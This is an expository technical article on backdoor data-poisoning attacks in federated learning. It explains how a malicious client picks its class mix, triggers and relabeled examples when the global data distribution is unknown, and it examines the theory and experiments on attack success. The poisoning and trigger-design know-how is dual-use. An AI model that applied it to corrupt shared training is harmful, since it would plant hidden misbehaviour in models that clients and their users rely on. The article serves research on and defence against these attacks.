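# How a Backdoor Attacker in Federated Learning Chooses Its Data When the Global Distribution Is Unknown

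## Federated learning, backdoors and what the attacker can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each *client*, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are private and probably quite unlike the public datasets a company could use instead.

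Nobody inspects the clients' records, so a malicious client can train on altered ones. In a *backdoor attack*, it does this to teach the shared model a hidden rule. The model gives the answer the attacker wants on inputs that contain a *trigger*, a mark the attacker chose, and works normally on other inputs. The attacker has to pick examples to train on. Its own records are a fair guide to other clients' data if all clients hold similar data, but may be a poor guide if they don't.

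### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, also comes from McMahan and colleagues. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. Each of these clients starts from $w_t$, makes one or more training passes over its own data, and returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average. If $K$ clients take part, client $k$ trains on $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total of all the $n_k$, the new global model is

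$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

and the next round starts from there.

The weights matter for security because a client could claim more data than it has. If ten clients have 600 examples each, each has a weight of one tenth, but if one of them reports 5,400 examples, its weight rises to one half. For this reason, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every client the same weight, $1/K$, in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. They also point out that some attack papers weight clients by data size and others weight them equally, so two papers' results can differ even when their attacks are the same.

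With equal weights, one malicious client among ten shifts the global model by only a tenth of the change it made to its own copy. The other nine copies learn nothing about the trigger, and their training may well weaken the backdoor. The attacker can easily train the backdoor into its own copy, but the backdoor must also still work in the global model after averaging.

### What a backdoor is and how to score one

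The running example is adapted from *BadNets* (2017). A model sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. The attacker takes some training images, brightens a patch of pixels in the bottom right corner, and changes their labels to 7. The patch is the trigger and 7 is the *target class*. The true class of a patched image is its *source class*, so a 3 with a patch has source class 3. In the original experiments, which used centralised training, that corner was dark in every clean image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

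Most studies use an all-to-one attack, in which the attacker wants the model to classify any patched digit as, for example, a 7. Other attacks are one-to-one, with a single source class. Dao and colleagues mention a test of the attack method Neurotoxin that used class 5 as the source and class 2 as the target. The type of attack affects which data the attacker chooses, because an all-to-one backdoor must work on nine kinds of digit and a one-to-one backdoor on only one.

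The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR). In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) add the trigger to half of the test images and report the share that the global model assigns to the target class, excluding images already in that class. Suppose the target class is seven and there are 1,000 test images with the trigger, 100 of each digit. The 100 sevens are excluded, and if the model labels 720 of the other 900 as sevens, the ASR is 80%. Without the exclusion, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% just by reading the sevens correctly.

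ASR is hard to interpret without ordinary accuracy, because a backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working, whereas an untargeted attacker wants to degrade its overall performance. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, draws this distinction and warns that training accuracy, whether the global model's or each client's, may not be enough to reveal a backdoor.

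### How clients' data differ

The simplest case is IID data (independent and identically distributed), where every client's data are a random sample from the *global distribution*, the distribution of all clients' training data combined. McMahan and colleagues built such a case by shuffling the 60,000 training images of the digit dataset MNIST and dealing 600 to each of 100 clients, so each client holds about 60 of each digit. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss (training error) of model $w$ on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ is the average loss on all the data, random dealing gives $\mathbb{E}[F_k(w)] = f(w)$, which means that the loss on a client's own data equals, on average, the loss on all the data.

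Real clients rarely look like this. Heterogeneity is the general word for the departure from IID, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts its forms by splitting client $i$'s distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ into two factors, $P_i(x,y) = P_i(x \mid y)\,P_i(y)$. Three forms matter most here:

- *Label skew*: the class shares $P_i(y)$ vary between clients. Pictures of kangaroos come from Australia and from zoos.
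- *Different inputs within a class*: $P_i(x \mid y)$ varies. Photos of parked cars in winter show snow in some parts of the United States and none in others. Among digits, one client's writers might cross their sevens and another's might not.
- *Different amounts*: some clients hold far more data than others.

The same survey also describes a case where clients label the same input differently, as people do when judging the sentiment of a sentence. Real datasets probably mix all of these cases.

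The terms in this list are not fully settled. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) defines label skew as a difference in $P(y \mid x)$, where the same input has different labels. But its example, hospitals that specialise in different diseases, fits a difference in $P(y)$, which is how most experiments use the term.

Label skew also gets most of the attention because researchers can count it. Differences between inputs within a class are harder to quantify, which *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) attributes to ambiguous definitions. Experimenters therefore tend to split an ordinary dataset by label. With handwritten digits, for example, we can learn a fair amount from such splits about clients that have too many sevens, but rather little about clients whose sevens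 are written unusually.

There are two common ways to make the split. One is to cap the number of classes per client, a method that the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) traces to the original federated averaging experiments. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients had only two digits. They called this split pathological, and meant it as a stress test. Zawad and colleagues turn the cap into a *Heterogeneity Index* (HI). With $C$ classes in the dataset and at most $c$ per client,

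$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}$$

For ten digits, the index is 0 with a cap of ten, 0.56 with a cap of five, 0.89 with a cap of two and 1 with a cap of one. The index doesn't reflect which classes a client has. A client with only 3s and 8s has the same cap as a client with only 1s and 7s, but a backdoor attacker might get very different results with the two sets.

The other way is to draw each client's class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose draws are lists of shares that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) uses $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $q$ is the client's list of shares, $p$ is a reference mix (equal shares of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs) and $\alpha$ sets how closely clients follow that mix. A class with reference share $p_j$ has a standard deviation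 of $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)/(\alpha+1)}$ across clients. With reference shares of 10%, this is about 3 percentage points at $\alpha = 100$ and about 24 at $\alpha = 0.5$, where many clients have almost no examples of most classes.

Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the attack literature and use 0.5 themselves. These values are comparable only if the recipe is the same. If 0.5 is the parameter for each of the ten classes separately, the scatter is about 12 points instead of 24. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* describes another version, which draws, for each class, the share of examples that each client receives. This leaves the dataset's class totals unchanged but gives clients different amounts of data.

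Whatever the recipe, the global class shares are an average of the clients' shares, weighted by size. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) gives the formula: if client $i$ has class shares $q_i$ and $n_i$ of the $n$ examples, then

$$p = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, q_i$$

Here, $p$ is the mix that the clients actually hold, which may differ from the reference mix of the Dirichlet draw. An experimenter can easily compute $p$, but a client knows only its own $q_i$ and $n_i$.

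### What the attacker sees and controls

The attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) might be someone whose malware has infected a few smartphones. This attacker controls the entire training process, but only on those phones. The threat model below combines that paper's assumptions with those of Zawad and colleagues, Dao and colleagues, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

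- The attacker sees the data on its own clients, and can pool them if it has several clients.
- It sees the current global model in every round in which the server picks one of its clients.
- It knows the task: what the inputs look like, what the classes are, and what kind of model the clients are training.
- It controls its clients' training completely, including the examples, the labels, the learning rate and the update that goes back to the server.
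- It does not see other clients' data.
- It does not see other clients' individual updates, only the global model that comes out of the averaging.
- It does not see the global class shares.

The server and the remaining clients follow the rules. Dao and colleagues add that the attacker does not know how the server combines the updates, which seems realistic for a deployed system.

How often the attacker gets to act depends on the setting. When the server picks a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, it may never pick the same phone twice, so an attacker with one phone sees at most one version of the model. When the clients are a handful of hospitals or banks, most of them join every round. Experiments tend to fall in between. For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues simulate 100 clients, ten of them controlled by the attacker, and the server picks ten clients at random each round.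 On average, a round includes one malicious client, but about a third of rounds include none.

An attacker with this much control could also tamper with the update directly, for instance by scaling it up to outweigh the others. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls this model update poisoning and treats data poisoning, where the attacker changes only its training examples, as a special and possibly weaker case of it. An attacker can combine the two, and it still needs training examples to produce the update that it scales. When Zawad and colleagues multiplied the malicious clients' weights by 5 and by 10, the ASR rose only slightly and the model's ordinary accuracy fell. They ran their main experiments without scaling, which makes the effect of the data easier to see.

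### Class mix, triggered examples and trigger design

An attacker preparing its data makes three decisions that are easy to confuse. Before adding any trigger, it chooses the mix of classes its clients will train on, called the *malicious data distribution*. It also chooses which of those examples get the trigger and the new label, and what the trigger looks like.

Much research concerns what the trigger looks like. Dao and colleagues use square patches from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10 pixels, depending on the size of the images. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the attacker uses an image-editing model to add a trigger that belongs to the scene, either black sunglasses on a person or a small blue cap symbol above a traffic sign. These choices mostly leave the class mix open, since an attacker could train on patches or sunglasses with balanced or unbalanced classes. The exception is a trigger that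 exists in only one class. If the attacker wants the model to classify every green car as a bird without any change to the picture, it needs pictures of green cars, so the choice of trigger determines part of the class mix.

The subject here is the class mix of the attacker's data, along with the choice of triggered examples where the mix restricts it. Two attackers in the digit example can differ in class mix alone. Each controls one client with 600 images, puts the same corner patch on 300 of them and relabels those as 7. They therefore have the same *attack scale* (the number of malicious clients) and *attack budget* (the number of poisoned examples). The first attacker has 60 images of every digit, while the second has 300 threes and 300 eights. The first can patch images from all nine source classes. The second can patch only threes and eights, and its unpatched images are limited to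 those two digits as well.

An even spread of digits resembles the global distribution only if the global distribution is also even, and the attacker can't see whether it is. Zawad and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) changes significantly with the malicious data distribution, so the attacker's choice of data matters. We therefore need to find out which class mix makes the global model learn the trigger, and whether an attacker that sees only its own data, the global model and the task description could know which mix that is.

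## Why local data gives no reference when clients differ

When the data are IID, an attacker's own records are a random sample of the global distribution. If it wants its data to resemble everyone's, it can keep its classes in the proportions it already has. Zawad and colleagues call the overall distribution "a public secret" in this case. They argue that when clients differ, the attacker has no such reference, which makes the class mix harder to choose than the number of malicious clients or poisoned examples.

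The papers don't calculate how far the attacker's own data would be from the global distribution. We do so below for the splits that experimenters use, with our own chi-squared calculations based on textbook variance formulas.

### How far one client is from the global mix

Zawad and colleagues mostly measure mismatch with the *chi-squared distance*. If class $j$ has share $q_j$ in the attacker's data and share $p_j$ in all clients' data, and there are $C$ classes, then

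$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{(q_j - p_j)^2}{p_j}$$

The distance is zero when the two mixes match. Suppose the global data contain the ten digits in equal shares. An attacker with equal amounts of five digits is at a distance of 1, one with equal amounts of two digits is at 4, and one with a single digit is at 9, the maximum. A distance of 1 is already large, since Zawad and colleagues found lower attack success rates at larger distances in an experiment where distances only went up to 0.9.

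Now suppose the data are IID and the attacker's client has $n_k$ examples. The share $q_j$ is then $p_j$ on average, with variance $p_j(1-p_j)/n_k$. Dividing each variance by $p_j$ and adding up the classes gives the expected distance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi^2] = \sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{1-p_j}{n_k} = \frac{C-1}{n_k}$$

With ten classes and 250 examples, this is 0.036. With 600 examples, as in the MNIST split by McMahan and colleagues, it is 0.015. The formula holds for any global mix of classes. If 40% of all digits are sevens, about 40% of the attacker's digits will be sevens too.

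For heterogeneous clients, suppose each client's shares come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $b$ for every class, around a balanced global mix. Each share now has variance $\frac{1}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)/(Cb+1)$, and the same steps give

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi^2] = \frac{C-1}{Cb+1}$$

With ten classes, the expected distance is 0.82 at $b=1$, 1.5 at $b=0.5$ and 4.5 at $b=0.1$. These values don't depend on the number of examples, because the formula treats the client's data as an exact copy of its shares. If the client instead draws its examples at random from those shares, the expected distance at $b=0.5$ is 1.53 with 250 examples and 1.50 with 25,000. Under IID data, a hundred times more examples would cut the distance by a factor of a hundred. When clients differ, more examples give the attacker a more precise estimate of its own client's mix, but that mix still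 differs from the global one.

The expected distance depends heavily on how a paper parameterizes the Dirichlet distribution. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) sets the parameter to 0.5 for each class, which gives an expected distance of 1.5 with ten classes. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* uses $\alpha = Cb$, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives an expected distance of 6 with the same number of classes.

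The formula changes when a paper draws once per class instead of once per client, because a client's shares then also depend on the number of clients. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) uses this version and shows that clients hold only two or three classes at a parameter of 0.05. With many clients and equally large classes, the average distance should still be close to $(C-1)/(Cb+1)$. With few clients it is smaller, and with a single client it is zero because that client holds all the data.

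Authors sometimes confuse the two versions. *FedAgain* (2026), a paper on identifying kidney stones, draws per class but credits the method to *Measuring the Effects*, which draws per client. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to test methods for heterogeneous data, and that more ways to split a dataset have appeared as a result.

### Unknown shares and missing examples

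The attacker has two problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. It doesn't know each class's share of the global data (the reference problem), and it may not have examples of every class (the supply problem).

Suppose somebody gave the attacker the exact global shares. It could then drop some examples and repeat others until its mix was as close as possible to the global one, but only within the classes it holds. If those classes make up a share $s$ of the global data, the best it can do is to keep them in their global proportions, so that $q_j = p_j/s$ for each class it holds. Because the chi-squared distance also equals $\sum_j q_j^2/p_j - 1$, the smallest possible distance is

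$$\chi^2_{\min} = \sum_{j\ \text{held}} \frac{p_j}{s^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{s} - 1$$

This minimum is 1.0 for an attacker whose classes cover half of the global data and 0.25 for one whose classes cover 80%. The attacker from the previous section has 300 threes and 300 eights. Those two classes cover 20% of a balanced dataset, so its minimum is 4. Its even split of the two digits already achieves that, so knowing more about the global shares would not help it.

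The formula also overrates the attacker's data because it ignores variety within a class. If the attacker has six images of the digit seven and repeats each one ten times, the class share looks right, but the client still trains on only six different sevens. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, assume a better-equipped attacker that can add altered copies of its own images, images from public datasets or synthetic images to classes where it has too few. They accept that some attackers will be able to do this better than others.

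The reference problem looks different. An attacker with plenty of examples of every class but no idea of the global shares might simply use equal amounts of each. If there are two classes and the global split is 80/20, the distance of this uniform guess is

$$\frac{(0.5-0.8)^2}{0.8} + \frac{(0.5-0.2)^2}{0.2} = 0.1125 + 0.45 = 0.56$$

Most of this comes from the smaller class, because the formula divides by the global share. A rare class can account for almost all of the distance. For example, if nine classes each have 11% of the global data and a tenth has 1%, a uniform guess is nearly right for the nine common classes. Its distance is still 0.82, the same as for a typical client at $b=1$, and 0.81 of that comes from the rare class.

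For balanced data, however, the uniform guess is exactly right, which somewhat weakens the claim by Zawad and colleagues. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size and MNIST's nearly so, and experimenters often divide the whole dataset among their simulated clients. An attacker that guesses equal class shares then has an almost perfect reference without seeing anyone else's data, however uneven the clients are. An attacker lacks a reference only if clients differ and the global mix is also uneven in a way the attacker can't guess from the task. This is probably common outside benchmarks (hospitals don't see all diseases equally often), but researchers who test only on balanced datasets could easily miss it.

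Even then, the attacker's own data carry some information about the global distribution. In the Dirichlet model, a client's shares are very noisy but equal the global shares on average. When they are drawn around the actual global shares $p$, as in $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, their expected distance from $p$ is $(C-1)/(\alpha+1)$, whether or not $p$ is balanced. In the 80/20 example, this is lower than the uniform guess's 0.56 if $\alpha$ is above about 0.8. The attacker would need to know roughly how much clients differ to tell whether its own shares or the uniform guess is likely to be closer, and it can't learn that from one client's data. It could also try to estimate the hidden shares from the global model.

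### More malicious clients also means a better mix

An attacker that controls several clients can pool their data. If $m$ malicious clients have equal amounts of data and their shares are independent Dirichlet draws, averaging divides the variance of each share by $m$, and so the expected distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi^2] = \frac{C-1}{m(Cb+1)}$$

For ten balanced classes:

| Dirichlet parameter per class | 1 malicious client | 5 pooled | 10 pooled |
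|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$ | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| $b=0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| $b=0.1$ | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Pooling also gives attackers more digits to choose from. In the split where each client has only two digits, a lone attacker can't get below a distance of 4. Ten such clients, if their digits are random, hold about nine of the ten digits between them, and with nine digits the minimum distance is 0.11.

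So attack scale and mismatch are not independent. If a researcher raises the number of malicious clients from one to ten and lets them share their data, their combined class mix also gets about ten times closer to the global one. A higher ASR could come from either change. To separate the two, the researcher has to fix the malicious class mix while changing the number of clients, or the reverse.

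I expect the independence assumption to fail for many real attackers. For example, malware that spreads through one school or company infects phones whose owners have similar data. If the class shares of any two malicious clients have a correlation of 0.3, the expected distance for ten pooled clients at $b=0.5$ is 0.56, compared with 0.15 under independence, and it stays above 0.45 however many clients the attacker adds.

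### The weight divergence bound

The best-known theoretical result on why a mismatch would affect the model concerns ordinary training. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares federated averaging with central training on all clients' data together, with both starting from the same weights (the model's parameters). It defines *weight divergence* as the gap between the resulting weights, relative to the size of the central model's weights.

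Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Let $g_j(w)$ be the average gradient for examples of class $j$ at weights $w$. A central step uses the mixture $\sum_j p_j g_j(w)$, while a client with class shares $q_j$ uses $\sum_j q_j g_j(w)$. A client with too many sevens takes a step that suits sevens too well. In their proof, Zhao and colleagues bound the gap between client $k$'s weights and the central weights after local step $t$:

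$$\lVert w_t^{k} - w_t^{\text{cen}} \rVert \le a_k \lVert w_{t-1}^{k} - w_{t-1}^{\text{cen}} \rVert + \eta\, g_{\max} \sum_{j=1}^{C} |q_j - p_j|$$

Here, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class gradient at the central model's previous weights. The last term is the error that the client's class mix can add in each step. The factor $a_k$ depends on how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. It is at least 1, so earlier errors can grow. For example, if $a_k$ is 1.1 and the last term stays the same, the gap can reach 6.1 times that term five steps after a shared start.

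Averaging removes part of the error. If every client takes a single step and the server averages the steps, weighted by each client's amount of data, the result is exactly the step that central training would take, because the clients' class shares average out to the global shares. The mismatch causes lasting error only when clients take several steps between rounds, which they normally do to reduce communication.

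The bound uses a sum of absolute differences, which Zhao and colleagues call the earth mover's distance. It ranges from 0 to 1.8 for ten balanced classes and never exceeds the square root of $\chi^2$. Unlike the chi-squared distance, it gives equal weight to differences in rare and common classes. For example, it is 0.6 for both a client at 50/50 in an 80/20 population and a client at 80/20 in a 50/50 population, while their chi-squared distances are 0.56 and 0.36.

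Zhao and colleagues tested the bound with ten clients at eight distances. The weight divergence after one round rose with the distance in every layer of the network, on both image datasets and a spoken-keyword dataset. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slowly at first, from 81% at a distance of 0 to 78% at 1.08, then steeply to 44% at 1.8, where each client has data from only one class. On MNIST it fell only from 98.6% to 92.2%.

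The bound doesn't prove that an attacker with an unusual mix will plant a weaker backdoor. It is an upper limit, so a large mismatch allows a large divergence but doesn't guarantee one. It also concerns the distance to a centrally trained model, and a model may or may not have a backdoor whether it is close to that one or far from it.

The assumptions don't fit a malicious client either. Zhao and colleagues assume that each class looks the same on every client, so that $g_j$ is shared and only the shares $q_j$ differ. An attacker that puts a patch on its threes and labels them 7 breaks this assumption, because its "sevens" look different from other clients' sevens. We could repair the bound by treating patched images as an eleventh class that only the attacker has. But if half of the attacker's images are patched, and patched images are a negligible share of the global data, the sum of absolute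 differences is at least 1.0, even if the attacker's mix of digits matches the global one. The attacker wants much of that deviation, because the patched images teach the model the trigger. The bound doesn't separate this useful deviation from the useless deviation of having too many threes.

Liu and colleagues build on the weight divergence idea and connect it indirectly to backdoors. They study an attacker that gets only one chance to insert a backdoor, early in training. At that stage the honest clients' updates are large, so they dilute the backdoor in the round when it is inserted and overwrite it in later rounds. Near the end of training, these updates shrink and largely cancel out. Before inserting the backdoor, the malicious clients therefore train without a trigger, on data that match an estimate of the global distribution, to help the model converge sooner.

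In this argument, a good match makes the other clients' updates smaller but doesn't help the attacker's model learn the trigger. Liu and colleagues describe the preparation as independent of the backdoor attack that follows. Their experiments use only MNIST. Their theory gives an attacker a reason to care about the global mix, but it wouldn't explain an effect from the mix of the poisoned data itself.

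### Backdoor theory mostly assumes the mismatch away

Theories of backdoors usually describe central training on one dataset, where the attacker's data comes from the same source as everyone else's. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) includes this in its definition of the attack, which covers two classes. The attacker poisons a share $\rho$ of the training data by taking inputs $X$ from the clean distribution, adding a constant trigger $\eta$ to each and relabeling the results as class 0.

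If we measure a model's error by the absolute difference between predicted and true probabilities, their upper bound simplifies to

$$r^{\text{bd}} \le \frac{r^{\text{poi}} + h}{\rho}$$

where $r^{\text{bd}}$ is the expected error on triggered inputs and $r^{\text{poi}}$ is the expected error on the poisoned training distribution. The term $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies far from its class average in the direction of the trigger, where "far" means at least a quarter of the trigger's length. (The bound also requires the trigger to be long enough if it points along the line between the two class averages.) A backdoor thus works well if the model fits its training data, the poisoned share isn't tiny, and clean inputs rarely look as if they had the trigger. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best trigger points in the direction in which clean data vary least.

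Differences between clients' data could also make that choice a poor one. The pixels in the dark corner of the digit images barely vary, so a patch there stands out. But an attacker sees only its own images, and another client's scanner might leave a bright mark in the same corner, in which case the patch may stand out less in the global data.

For the class mix, a small extension of this kind of theory (again original arithmetic) suggests what a mismatch could cost. Suppose the model's error on patched images of source class $j$ is $e_j$, and patched images of a class look the same whoever took them. Let $p_j$ and $q_j$ now be the shares of class $j$ among the patched test images and among the attacker's patched images. Then

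$$\sum_j p_j e_j \le \max_j\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right) \sum_j q_j e_j$$

The left side is the error that determines the ASR, and the sum on the right is the error on patched images from the attacker's own mix of digits. If the attacker has at least a fifth of the proper share of every digit, the test error is at most five times the error on its own mix. If it has no examples of a digit, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound describes the worst case, though, and a model that learns the patch from 3s and 8s may well respond to it on a 5, since the patch is identical. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

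The ratio also shows that the chi-squared distance isn't obviously the right measure. Chi-squared divides by the global share, so it penalises an attacker heavily for having too much of a rare class and hardly at all for lacking one. An attacker that lacks a class with 1% of the global data can still reach a distance of 0.01. This may be reasonable for an all-to-one attack, where that class barely affects the ASR, but it would be badly misleading for a one-to-one attack that uses that class as its source.

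Other theoretical work makes similar assumptions. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the clean data come from one distribution and the learner minimises its error on the clean and poisoned examples together. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) studies attacks that leave the labels correct, and its proof relies on the unpoisoned part of the training set being an IID sample. Neither setting has clients, local training or averaging.

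*Attack of the Tails* (2020), which addresses federated learning, shows that, in the general case, a model that resists backdoors must also resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a model), which nobody knows how to guarantee. It also introduces backdoors built on inputs that are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. These backdoors rely on inputs unlike the global distribution, so matching that distribution more closely doesn't help every backdoor attack.

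The strongest result against the need for a reference comes from *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a single poisoned example can be enough, with high probability, even if the attacker has seen none of the other training data. Earlier proofs for a single example required the attacker to know either the exact training data or their exact distribution. Here, the attacker doesn't need to know the class shares, but must know a limit on how large inputs can be, the number of training examples, the learning algorithm and its settings, the type of model and the range of its outputs. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model, and for neural networks, it must also know a limit on how sharply the model's output can change near the poisoned example.

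The proof for linear classifiers works because the poisoned example points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean example, whatever its class, so the clean examples can't cancel the poisoned example's effect on the model. The attacker later adds a multiple of the same vector to an input to set off the backdoor. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the global mix, but the proof requires a poisoned example whose size grows with the size of the training set. Peinemann and colleagues expressly leave open whether a filter would catch such an example, although their tests on real datasets needed much smaller examples than the proof does.

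The proof's setting differs from that of a federated learning attacker who patches ordinary images. The attacker's poisoned examples contain recognisable digits, so they are far from orthogonal to the clean data, and the model could learn to rely on the digit as well as the patch. The proof also covers one learner that trains on all the data at once, whereas a federated server would average the attacker's weights with those of clients that never saw the poisoned example.

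## Federated experiments that vary the attacker's data

Theory does not establish how much an unusual class mix weakens a backdoor. In federated learning, the experiments that come closest to an answer are by Zawad and colleagues, who kept the honest clients' data fixed and changed only the mix of classes on the malicious clients. Most other federated studies divide the whole dataset again for each test, so the honest clients' data change too.

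### Datasets, clients and attack

The three datasets are CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Sent140. The last two come from LEAF, a benchmark that divides data among clients more realistically than a random split does.

| | FEMNIST | Sent140 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | handwritten characters | sentiment of tweets | small photographs |
| Classes | 62 | 2 | 10 |
| Training / test examples | 49,644 / 4,964 | 6,553 / 655 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
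| Clients in total / per round | 179 / 17 | 50 / 10 | 200 / 20 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 10 | 500 |
| HI when held constant | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

An average client has about 277 characters, 131 tweets or 250 photographs, and makes one pass over them per round. The image models are small convolutional networks with four or six layers, and the tweet model is a small recurrent network.

By default, half of the clients in each round are malicious, and they put the trigger on half of the examples in every batch, so about a quarter of all examples in a round carry a trigger. The attack splits the trigger into pieces, and different malicious clients train on different pieces. Otherwise, malicious clients train with the same settings as honest ones.

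The Heterogeneity Index (HI) in the last row depends on the cap on classes per client. On FEMNIST, an HI of 0.2 means a cap of about 50 of the 62 classes. On CIFAR-10, an HI of exactly 0.5 is impossible, since a cap of five classes gives 0.56 and a cap of six gives 0.44. Sent140 has two classes, so its HI can only be 0 or 1.

### Attack success as heterogeneity rises

Zawad and colleagues first varied the HI between 0 and 1 and ran the attack ten times at each level, with a different malicious data distribution each time. As the HI rose, the median ASR fell and the ten results spread further apart. They show this only in box plots, with no numbers in the text. The pattern was the same when they used Gaussian sampling instead of a cap on classes to make clients differ. The paper also mentions a check with Dirichlet splits, but its appendix contains only the Gaussian one.

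We can't infer much about the attacker's data from the falling median, because the cap applies to every client. Honest clients with two or three classes each also send more lopsided updates, and this alone might change how well the backdoor survives.

The wider spread is more informative. When the cap is high, the ten malicious distributions can all include every class and may look much alike, but when it is low, one attacker might have cats and trucks and another frogs and ships. The results spread out as the cap fell, as expected if the ASR depends on the attacker's mix of classes.

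On Sent140, the "trend" consists of only two points. At an HI of 1, each client has only positive or only negative tweets. If the target class is positive, a malicious client with only positive tweets can add the trigger to them, but they are already labeled positive, so the model can classify them correctly without using the trigger. A lower ASR at this level might just mean that fewer malicious clients had tweets from outside the target class.

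### Twenty-five class mixes with the same honest clients

In the second experiment, Zawad and colleagues tried 25 malicious data distributions on each dataset, while holding the HI at the values in the table and leaving the honest clients' data unchanged. The ASR varied significantly across these distributions.

For each distribution, the paper reports the average ASR over 20 rounds of attack. It is unclear how this works for Sent140, whose training lasts only ten rounds. Rounds from one training run aren't independent, because each starts from the model produced by the previous one. The average therefore doesn't show how much the ASR would change if someone retrained the model with the same malicious mix and different random choices. The paper gives no error estimates, so chance could explain some of the differences.

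Test set size is a smaller problem. The CIFAR-10 figure is based on about 4,500 triggered images, so its standard error is below one percentage point. On Sent140, only about 160 triggered tweets remain after excluding the target class (assuming balanced classes), so the standard error can reach about four points.

### Class mix against scale and budget

Zawad and colleagues next compared the effects of class mix, attack scale and attack budget by varying all three. They arranged the attack success rates in heat maps by scale and budget. When they added malicious clients, they split the same total budget evenly among them all. The heat maps showed no clear pattern on any dataset. Two other attack methods gave the same result on the image datasets.

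From this, the paper concludes that the malicious data distribution is a "dominant factor" that often outweighs scale and budget. The lack of a pattern only weakly supports that conclusion. If the class mix changes from one cell to the next, it could hide the effect of scale and budget, but so could ordinary variation between training runs. The paper doesn't report how many runs were done for each cell.

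The fixed budget also makes the result less surprising. If ten malicious clients share the poisoned examples that five had before, each has half as many, and the total is unchanged. *SPA* (2025), which proposes another backdoor attack, reports that the ASR generally rose when the number of malicious clients went from one to five. Its other settings stayed at their defaults, so the additional clients probably brought more poisoned examples, and both results can be right. If malicious clients pool their data, adding clients also improves their class mix, as the earlier calculation showed.

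Zawad and colleagues provide better evidence in a later pair of heat maps, which sort the malicious mixes by their chi-squared distance from the training data. One map plots distance against budget and the other against scale. Attacks with a lower distance generally had a higher ASR, and some beat attacks with a larger budget and a larger distance. Random variation between runs wouldn't produce that ordering.

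I'd still be careful with the word "dominant", because whether the mix matters more than the budget depends on how far the experimenter changes each one. Doubling an already large budget might be a smaller change than going from a perfect match to a bad mismatch. With a quarter of all examples already carrying a trigger, adding more poison may have little effect.

### How strong is the link with distance?

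Zawad and colleagues also plotted ASR against chi-squared distance and fitted a straight line. They call the correlation strong and note that the points lie closer together at small distances. They found that four other distance measures, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, also work well, but show results only for chi-squared.

The text doesn't give a correlation coefficient, a slope or a margin of error, so "strongly correlated" could describe quite different results. The experiment follows the set-up with 25 distributions per dataset, and with 25 points, a correlation of about 0.4 is only just distinguishable from zero by the usual 5% test.

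The paper prints ASR values by distance only for a test of a defence, in which attackers matched their data to false class shares. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 84% at a distance of zero, 33% at 0.5, 23% at 0.7 and 18% at 0.9. Most of the drop occurs before 0.5, so the relationship is probably not linear. The main text reports a smaller drop for the same kind of test, from 80% to an average of 46% at a distance of about 0.8. In the appendix, the ASR is already 33% or lower at 0.7 on all three datasets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

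Distances also aren't directly comparable across datasets. With balanced classes, the maximum distance is 1 on Sent140, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 61 on FEMNIST. A distance of 0.9 on Sent140 means that about 97% of the attacker's tweets have the same sentiment. On FEMNIST, an attacker whose data is split equally among 33 of the 62 characters is at about the same distance.

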